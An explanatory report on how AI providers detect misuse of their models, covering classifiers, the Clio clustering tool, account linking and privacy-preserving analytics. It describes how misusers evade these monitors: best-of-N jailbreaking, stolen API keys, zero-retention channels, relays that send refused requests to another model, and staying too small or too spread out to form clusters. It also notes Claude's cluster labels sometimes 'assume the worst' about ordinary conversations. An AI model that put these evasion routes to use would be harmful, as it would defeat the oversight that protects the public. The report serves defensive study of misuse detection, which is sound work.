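# Detecting misuse of AI models from usage data, and where the inference fails

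## What AI providers can see and what they try to infer from it

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers use their AI models over the internet, through a chat application or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Each request leaves records on the provider's systems. These records, called usage telemetry, include the content of conversations, their timing and volume, and the associated account, payment and network details. Providers search usage telemetry for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its answers.

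The quality of this detection now affects when new models reach the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These are models that score a message, conversation or account for a given kind of misuse. He said they "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The six weeks in that headline refer to a separate decision to put off training Anthropic's next model, mainly to secure it and to work on how reliably it behaves as intended (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

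### The records and the levels at which providers read them

Content is what the user sends and what the model returns. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. These logs can include prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs.

Someone who cannot read the content of messages can still learn something from their timing and volume. One researcher whom Anthropic investigated exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Another account exchanged tens of thousands within days, and it turned out to belong to a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls.

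Account details include the name, email address and phone number that a person gives at sign-up, which Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists together with payment information. Some users also supply proof of identity. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, notes that this can include a template of the user's facial geometry under the version of the policy effective July 8, 2026. The policy text that ConductAtlas reproduces also mentions connection and device details, including the IP address, internet service provider, time zone setting and several sorts of device identifier. Investigators use this information. In the reseller relay case, Anthropic noticed that someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and traced the operators' logins to network relays that a banned group of accounts had also used.

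A provider can read the same records at five levels:

- the message, a single request and its answer
- the session, one conversation or one run of an automated task
- the account, everything that happens under one login or API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software)
- the actor, the person or group behind the activity, who may use many accounts or share one
- the whole population of users

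Accounts don't always correspond one-to-one with actors. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a small freelance team that was writing software for autonomous attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. In the reseller relay, by contrast, more than a dozen unrelated customers used one account. Stolen API keys make it even harder to match accounts to actors. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 rotated through stolen keys, so the malicious requests blended into the traffic of the keys' real owners.

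At the population level, the provider looks for kinds of activity rather than particular people. Anthropic has done this with Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic, and in a review of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. In that review, the company found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### One request or many

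A provider can block a request based on a single message, without keeping a record of it afterwards. A classifier scores the incoming request, and the provider withholds the answer if the score is high enough. Blocking is useful. For example, a researcher who wanted Claude's help with experiments on bird flu in mammals could get it only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger models robustly block such work.

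But some misuse involves no message that looks harmful on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like an ordinary role-play, and Anthropic concluded that no single exchange could have revealed the deception or the charges to the victims. Misuse by a buyer for Russian defence customers was hard to see for the same reason. The buyer asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked mundane.

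Providers can recognize other kinds of misuse by repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as an example of an attack that is visible only across multiple requests.

To find such patterns, a provider has to store records and compare them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then discarding the data is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic was defending an unpopular storage rule, so one might trust the argument a little less. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because it was reassuring customers that they would not have to accept such storage, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier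 models* (2026) still concedes that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together.

### From record to ban

Raw records are of little use until someone turns them into features, which are quantities or categories that a program can compare. Examples include the number of blocked requests on an account in a week, the age of the account, and the country its connection seems to come from. A classifier or a simple rule combines features into a score. When the score crosses the provider's threshold, the system raises an alert for people to review.

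Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the process in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from the company's detection tools and enforcement team, but also from intelligence partners and public sources, so a case doesn't always start with usage data. Investigators then review the activity to work out what the actor was doing and how. They attribute it to a particular person or group "where the evidence allows", but the company can ban an account without knowing who is behind it. The team then uses its findings to improve the classifiers. Investigators' verdicts serve as labels, which engineers need to train and test the next detector. Where relevant, the team also shares its findings with governments, industry partners and the public.

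A case from May 2026 went through nearly the whole sequence. Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Reviewers saw that the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic opened a full investigation. The investigation uncovered a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers sent its traffic through American infrastructure to hide its origin, and they built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

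Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic was still banning accounts from the same cluster when it published the case. An actor may well continue after a ban cuts off their accounts, so the lasting benefit of a case like this is mostly what the investigators learned.

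### Intent, consequence and proxies

Whether something counts as misuse depends on what the person means to do and what happens as a result. A provider can observe neither, so it has to guess at both from the text of a request, the time it arrived and the address it came from. Every signal is therefore a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for what the provider wants to know. For example, a count of flagged requests may stand in for whether somebody is preparing harm.

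Intent is hardest to infer in biology, because so much of the work is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to develop new painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also included molecules that paralyse. Anthropic concluded from such cases that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, and that a classifier therefore cannot permit all the good uses while preventing the bad ones.

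Users sometimes state their intent, but Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated, so a detector that relies on it will tend to catch less sophisticated actors. Even knowing a user's intent may not reveal misuse. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers in making biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

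Anthropic banned the venom researcher for evading its regional restrictions. A provider can establish with some confidence that a user has disguised their location, and it can act on that without determining what the peptides were for. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

Consequences are no easier to infer. Providers try to estimate uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than without it. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher's uplift was mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, based on the exchanges and on what those two models can do. The method is sensible, but the result is still an estimate, because the exchanges show only part of what happened in the laboratory.

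### How to measure a detector

Since signals are only proxies, a detector will miss some misuse and flag some innocent people. Four quantities describe how well it performs. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts, 20 of them are engaged in misuse, and a detector flags 65.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
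| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that misuse the model, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of those accounts that the detector flags, 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that misuse the model, 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

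People often confuse the last two, taking a false-positive rate of 5% to mean that only one alert in twenty is wrong. In this example, three alerts in four are wrong because innocent accounts greatly outnumber the others. Precision falls further as misuse gets rarer. The table also shows the truth about all 1,000 accounts, which a real provider doesn't have. The provider can estimate precision by investigating the 65 flagged accounts. Sensitivity is much harder to know, because the four accounts it missed are among 935 that nobody has looked at.

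### What providers cannot see

Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep the content of a customer's requests. Businesses with confidential material often insist on this arrangement. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an older version, "Legacy ZDR", in which the company stores neither prompts nor responses after returning the answer, except when content is flagged or the law requires storage. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so some monitoring remains. But the provider loses the many unremarkable requests around a flagged one, which it would need to find a pattern.

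The chikungunya platform used this gap by running its researchers' traffic through a zero-retention service, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans. But the platform's developers did some of their own work with Claude outside that channel, and much of what Anthropic learned about the platform probably came from that work.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable class of models. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept, and the company then announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of them and send any flags to the customer's staff, without an Anthropic employee needing to read the content. Until the system was ready, eligible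 customers were to have zero data retention on two of the models that the June rule covered. Under OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can decide on enforcement, though its staff do not see the content either. Anthropic's version seems well suited to a bank whose credentials someone has stolen, but it seems weaker if the customer is doing the harm, because the flags then go to the organisation responsible.

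A provider also has no records of what happens on other companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and another to make profile pictures, so each provider had records of only part of the operation. Companies can share what they find, as Anthropic did in this case, but one of them first has to notice the part it can see. No provider receives the requests sent to models that people download and run on their own machines. One actor in China, who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, connected it to a model of this kind on an internal network while also using Claude.

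Providers also try to infer what happens away from a computer. Anthropic judged that the bird flu group probably had physical access to virus samples, based on the labels and descriptions attached to its genome-sequencing data. In the drone case, the team claimed to have funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this.

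## Grouping conversations by topic to find abuse

Classifiers look for kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of. To find other kinds, a provider can group a large sample of conversations by topic and have people review the groups. Anthropic built Clio for this, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system in enough detail that other researchers have since made their own versions.

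### How Clio works

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. An analyst can narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

The next step is to extract each conversation's attributes, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Some, such as the number of turns, can simply be counted. For others, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the conversation and answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer is at most two sentences long and should leave out names and other identifying details. The choice of question affects the grouping, since a question about the task groups conversations by subject, while one about prompting style might group accounts that run the same script on many subjects.

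An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so one can picture each conversation as a point in space. A request for help with a broken dishwasher is near other requests about household repairs and far from trigonometry homework.

Clio groups the points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the clusters barely change. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their centres. Every point goes into exactly one cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. Anthropic uses up to many thousands of clusters but keeps the exact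 numbers secret, because they would help someone work out how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own cluster.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then describes each cluster. It takes 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

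Clio also builds a hierarchy, because thousands of titles are hard to browse. It embeds the clusters' titles and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicate proposals, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. The process repeats until the top level is small enough to read. Analysts can explore the result as a map or a tree and colour the clusters by another attribute, such as language.

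Tamkin and colleagues estimate that this process costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the small model to read them. At that rate, a million conversations would cost less than $500.

### What the tests leave unproved

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, on subjects from 20 known categories. Clio clustered the chats without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It identified the right category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

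On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the test itself, because Claude was evasive both when it wrote the chats and when it summarised them, and some of the 18 categories overlapped. That seems plausible, but the drop still matters because these are the subjects a safety team cares about most.

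The test was also easier than the real task. Clio received the list of top-level categories in advance. The categories averaged about a thousand chats each, so the test provides little evidence about rare subjects. And Claude wrote the chats as instructed, whereas a person with something to hide may disguise the subject. The 94% is good evidence that Clio can sort common, openly stated subjects into broad categories, but not that a small or disguised operation would show up as a cluster.

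Tamkin and colleagues also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the subjects discussed, though the model usually kept the more harmful ones. They found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

### Safety runs and the abuse they found

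When Anthropic uses Clio for research, several protections keep individuals out of the results. The models leave private details out of the summaries and cluster descriptions. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A final model audits the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

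Safety runs omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit. Anthropic tells its users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that the results can also be traced to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see these results. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers can read the conversations in it.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of abuse that Clio brought to light:

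- Many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) dates the discovery of this spam network to late September 2024. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and working together, which the rules forbid.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for one explicit conversation, and it removed these because of the coordination.
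- Several accounts with a large amount of traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

Several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio grouped them by meaning. Anthropic did not let Clio's output trigger bans automatically, so reviewers investigated the accounts before removing them. All three operations were large. A spammer needs many pages and a reseller needs many customers, so both produce the dense groups that clustering is good at finding. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters proved innocent, so the cases show that Clio can produce useful leads but not how often it does.

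Anthropic also used Clio when it didn't know what misuse to expect. In the months before the 2024 US general elections, it ran Clio on conversations about US politics and voting. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system, but reviewers examined some others more closely and removed accounts. Most of the activity that led to removals was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic prohibits. This could mean that more serious interference was rare on Claude, or that it didn't form recognisable clusters.

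In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model used this ability. Staff used the results to refine their safety measures and to act against accounts that broke the rules.

### Checking the classifiers against Clio

Providers can also use Clio to find where their other detectors go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 and had Claude rate how concerning each one was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half the variation in the other.

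The disagreements between Claude and the classifiers were more useful than the overall figure. The classifiers often flagged conversations in some clusters that Claude rated as being of little concern. These included requests for résumé advice, probably because the personal information in résumés makes the requests look like attempts to track someone. The classifiers also wrongly flagged programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

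In other clusters, the classifiers flagged conversations less often than Claude's ratings suggested they should. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the ground truth. This choice has some support, because the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers on 200 conversations. But if Claude and a classifier disagree, either may be wrong, and if both miss the same misuse, the comparison counts it as agreement. The false alarms on résumés and game statistics are convincing because a person can easily see that such conversations are harmless. The list of misuse that the classifiers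 missed is less reliable, since it can include only what Claude detected. Claude also rated each conversation separately, so the comparison would not reveal something like the search-engine spam network, where every conversation looked acceptable on its own.

### Why clustering misses rare misuse

Suppose a provider runs Clio on a million conversations and gets 5,000 clusters, averaging 200 conversations each. Three of the conversations come from someone who is preparing a biological weapon and presents the work as a problem in industrial fermentation.

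The algorithm is unlikely to give these three conversations their own cluster. An extra centre placed among them would shorten only three distances, while one that split an ordinary cluster could shorten up to 200. For the three to get the extra centre, it would have to reduce the squared distance for each of them by about 67 times as much as for the average conversation in the ordinary cluster. The three most likely end up in a cluster with 197 genuine questions about fermentation.

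The model that names the cluster is then given 50 of the 200 summaries, and there is a 42% chance that none of the three is among them. Even if one is, Clio instructs the model to write a title that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two, so the title will be about fermentation. The average concern rating won't help much either. If the three conversations get the maximum of 5 and the other 197 get a 1, the average for the cluster is 1.06.

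All this assumes that the sample includes all three conversations. If Clio had sampled one conversation in ten, the chance of getting all three would have been one in a thousand.

A safety team could instead search for individual conversations rated 5. That might work if the misuse is poorly disguised, but the team would then be finding it through the rating alone, without help from the clustering. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. They also say it cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

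*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes another Anthropic method, which examines one user in depth. A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process). A second step combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions, so that a reviewer can check whether they support its conclusions. Examining the interactions together makes it possible to recognise a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks, even though each click could be part of ordinary website testing.

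This method would put the three fermentation conversations side by side if they all came from one account, but if they came from three, someone would first have to link the accounts.

The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Sumers and colleagues prompted the model to flag overtly harmful behaviour even if their specification did not cover it, and it flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives. Human raters found 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. Reports on a user's overall activity are harder to check because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues describe these reports as highly reliable in practice, but don't publish the precision or sensitivity of the harm levels.

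### Privacy protections hide small groups

A minimum cluster size is meant to hide small groups, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them. But the limit hides a group planning an attack as well as one discussing a rare illness. To avoid this, Anthropic drops the limit in its safety runs, so users' privacy there depends on who may look at the results.

The research version may become even less useful for finding small groups, because Anthropic has said it will "substantially" raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the privacy audit that prompted this change. A team at Imperial College London could not identify any users, but did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026)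 found that personal information can leak through Clio's combined safeguards, and argues for a formal guarantee instead.

Differential privacy offers one. It limits how much any single record can affect what a system releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one conversation, and a procedure M that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

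P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Someone who sees the output can learn very little about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that does the same task as Clio under this guarantee. The system embeds conversations much as Clio does, but clusters them with a version of k-means that adds random noise and releases only the cluster centres. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's description using only the most frequent keywords. The system's total ε is the sum of the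 ε values for the clustering, size and keyword steps.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private Clio also appeared in Urania's results.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
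| Low | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high one. With stronger privacy, the algorithm found fewer usable centres and placed many of them far from any actual conversations. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared, but they suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain types of conversation. The remaining descriptions were no worse than those produced without privacy. A model asked to choose between the private and non-private summaries preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, though it gave both very low marks when it scored them separately. A readable set of topics therefore doesn't show that the system has kept the small ones.

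Liu and colleagues suggest that summaries of usage could help providers detect violations of their safety policies. This might work for common violations, but differential privacy by definition limits what anyone can detect from the released output. If δ is zero, adding one harmful conversation to the data can multiply the chance that a rule based only on this output raises an alarm by at most e^ε. The rule's chance of detecting a group of n harmful conversations is therefore at most e^(nε) times its false alarm rate.

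Google's use of Urania gives a realistic value of ε. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini models. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04, with δ at zero. If a rule based on such results gave a false alarm 1% of the time, its chance of detecting three harmful conversations would be at most 1.13%. The limit rises to about 7% for 50 conversations and about 55% for 100. The rule could therefore still detect a big spam network, but it would be barely more likely to detect three conversations about a weapon than to give a false alarm.

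Tucker-Ray and colleagues were describing ordinary use, so this did not matter for their purpose. They also excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations and any conversation that fitted none of their categories, both of which a safety team would want to look at.

Urania's guarantee covers single conversations. Liu and colleagues leave open the problem of extending it to everything a user has written. That broader guarantee would make it even harder to notice a single persistent account in the released results.

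### Clio's successors

Anthropic has kept Clio and renamed it Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only the aggregated results. Anthropic (2026) says it passes the aggregated data to its enforcement team when a study reveals violations of its policies.

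In the pilot, the outside researchers tested their questions on public chats, where they could check the answers, but some of the questions then produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals, though in a safety run, authorised staff can open the conversations and check.

In its guidance to the researchers, Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The prompts encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". A reviewer who only needs somewhere to start looking can tolerate this, but it is a serious flaw when measuring how common a harm is, and Anthropic advises against using the clusters for that. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. About 10% of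 Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into a single cluster.

Google researchers have tried to recover some of the detail that differential privacy removes. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want answered. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer them, and SHIP builds a tree of categories for each attribute. It then releases an artificial table that preserves the statistical relationships between the attributes, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. On a public collection of chats, an AI agent's accuracy on factual questions was on average 12.7 percentage points higher with SHIP's output than with output from the best earlier private method.

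SHIP still has trouble with small categories. It keeps a category drawn from the data only if the noisy count passes a threshold, and the threshold rises as the system divides its privacy allowance among more attributes and levels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and δ is one in a million, the count has to reach about 49. To fill the gaps, Chen and colleagues have a model suggest more categories from its general knowledge. A rare kind of abuse could get a category this way, although noise would still obscure a count of three. But the model would have to think of that kind of abuse without seeing it in the data, whereas Clio's main attraction was that nobody had to know what to look for.

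## Linking accounts and sessions to one operator

The fermentation example involved at most three accounts, but some actors use thousands. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to collect its answers as training data. A system that judged each account separately would have treated them as about 24,000 different customers.

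### What connects two accounts

Two accounts that share a payment card or a device identifier may have the same owner. Opening thousands of accounts takes payment cards, email addresses, devices and internet connections, and an actor who runs short of any of these will reuse them. Accounts created at nearly the same time may also have the same owner, because someone who registers accounts with a script tends to register many at once.

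Accounts can also resemble each other in how they use the model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, stand out. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times, which suggested that software was spreading the work among them.

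*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines the traces left by a dispatcher, the program that decides which account sends the next request. Suppose eight workers share 40 API keys, one per account, and a single counter hands out the keys in turn. Each worker waits for a complete answer before sending another request. At most eight of the 40 accounts are busy at any moment, and when an answer ends on one account, a new request soon starts on another. Forty unrelated customers would be unlikely to show this pattern for long.

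Linking accounts by the timing of their requests could help because content-based alarms identify only the accounts whose questions reveal misuse, usually a minority of the operator's pool. If one account is flagged, timing can help investigators find the others. The method might even work for customers with zero data retention, if the provider still keeps the times of their requests.

Linking accounts to each other doesn't reveal who runs them. To identify the operators, Anthropic used other details in the request metadata, which matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such timing is weak evidence by itself,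 since many customers rush to try a new model, but it can support a conclusion already based on metadata.

### How SynchroTrap turned similarity into groups

To find groups among thousands of accounts, investigators usually combine pairwise comparisons into a graph. Each account is a node, and the edge between two accounts is weighted by how similar they are. Investigators then remove the weak edges and treat the groups of accounts that remain connected as suspects.

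Social networks were linking accounts to a single operator more than a decade ago. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used on its own site and on Instagram. The researchers had noticed that malicious accounts often act at about the same time. In one case, 450 accounts that advertised diet pills uploaded spam photos over a week from a small set of internet addresses. Uploads by 450 randomly chosen ordinary users were much more spread out in time and across addresses.

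Cao and colleagues suspect the reason is economic. Attackers pay for machines by the hour, or use hijacked machines that may go offline, so they run many accounts from the same few places. Their customers also set deadlines, such as a certain number of followers within a certain number of days.

SynchroTrap records each action as a triple (U, T, C), where U is the account, T the time and C a "constraint object", meaning something the attacker is forced to reuse. For logins and photo uploads, C was the internet address. For page likes it was the page, and for follows on Instagram it was the account being followed. Actions by two accounts match if

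C₁ = C₂ and |T₁ − T₂| ≤ T_sim

where T_sim is a fixed interval, for example one hour. The similarity of two accounts is the Jaccard index of their sets of actions, A₁ and A₂:

Sim(U₁, U₂) = |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

The numerator is the number of matched pairs of actions. The denominator is the total number of actions by both accounts, with each matched pair counted once. If one account uploads 10 photos in a week, another uploads 12, and eight pairs of uploads match, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or about 0.57. The similarity ranges from 0 when no actions match to 1 when all of them do.

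The system draws an edge between two accounts if their similarity exceeds a threshold, then finds the connected components, which are sets of accounts linked by chains of edges. Unlike the k-means algorithm in Clio, this method leaves an account ungrouped if it resembles no other. But it can also group two accounts that have nothing in common if each resembles a third. A stricter method would look for dense groups, in which most members resemble most of the others.

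Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, which makes about 180 million billion possible pairs of accounts. SynchroTrap avoids most of these comparisons because two accounts can match only if they share a constraint object. It also compares accounts one day at a time and adds up the results each week. An earlier Facebook system, CopyCatch, used the same idea for page likes but assumed that a user performs each action only once. SynchroTrap can handle repeated actions such as logins.

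In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's security staff estimated SynchroTrap's precision by inspecting random samples of the accounts it found. For the three activities that other Facebook detectors already covered, those detectors had missed 76% to 98% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

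The high precision depends partly on a decision to discard small groups. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts because almost all accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious. The accounts in a 50-account operation could match perfectly and still escape detection. Nobody knows the system's sensitivity, because there was no list of the malicious accounts that every method missed.

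A malicious account may also have an innocent owner. When Facebook staff classified the accounts caught installing rogue apps, only 28.6% were fake. Attackers had hijacked 42.9% with malware and 21.4% by tricking the owners. Facebook therefore cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the account's group, so that owners would not lose what they had done themselves. AI providers have a similar problem with stolen API keys.

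Cao and colleagues also try to prove that SynchroTrap limits the damage from an attacker who has unlimited accounts and spreads out their actions. If the week contains w time windows, fewer than C(w, ⌊w/2⌋) accounts can act on one constraint object without being similar enough to group, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one-hour windows, w is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹. The proof may be correct, but nobody could open that many accounts. The main obstacle to spreading out is the extra time and money it takes.

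Cao and colleagues expected the approach to work for other services, such as webmail and online shops. On an AI service, the constraint object might be a payment card, a relay's address or a prompt template. The time condition seems harder to apply, because a company collecting training data can usually wait a few hours between requests, whereas fake likes lose their value after the customer's deadline.

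### Thousands of accounts with one actor behind them

In September 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. It was the largest copying campaign Anthropic had measured. The operators added a fixed prompt to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before answering, and saved the results to train Qwen. A fixed prompt makes the data easier to collect, but investigators can also search for it.

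Most of the campaign ran through two pools of fraudulent accounts. The first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and relays on home internet lines. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic now tries to attribute relay accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one by one.

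The reported size of a campaign depends on how many accounts investigators have linked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators in June about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The two periods overlap only partly, so some of the increase is probably new traffic, but some may be older traffic that Anthropic had not yet connected to Alibaba.

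Other companies spread their requests more thinly. Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts gives very different rates:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
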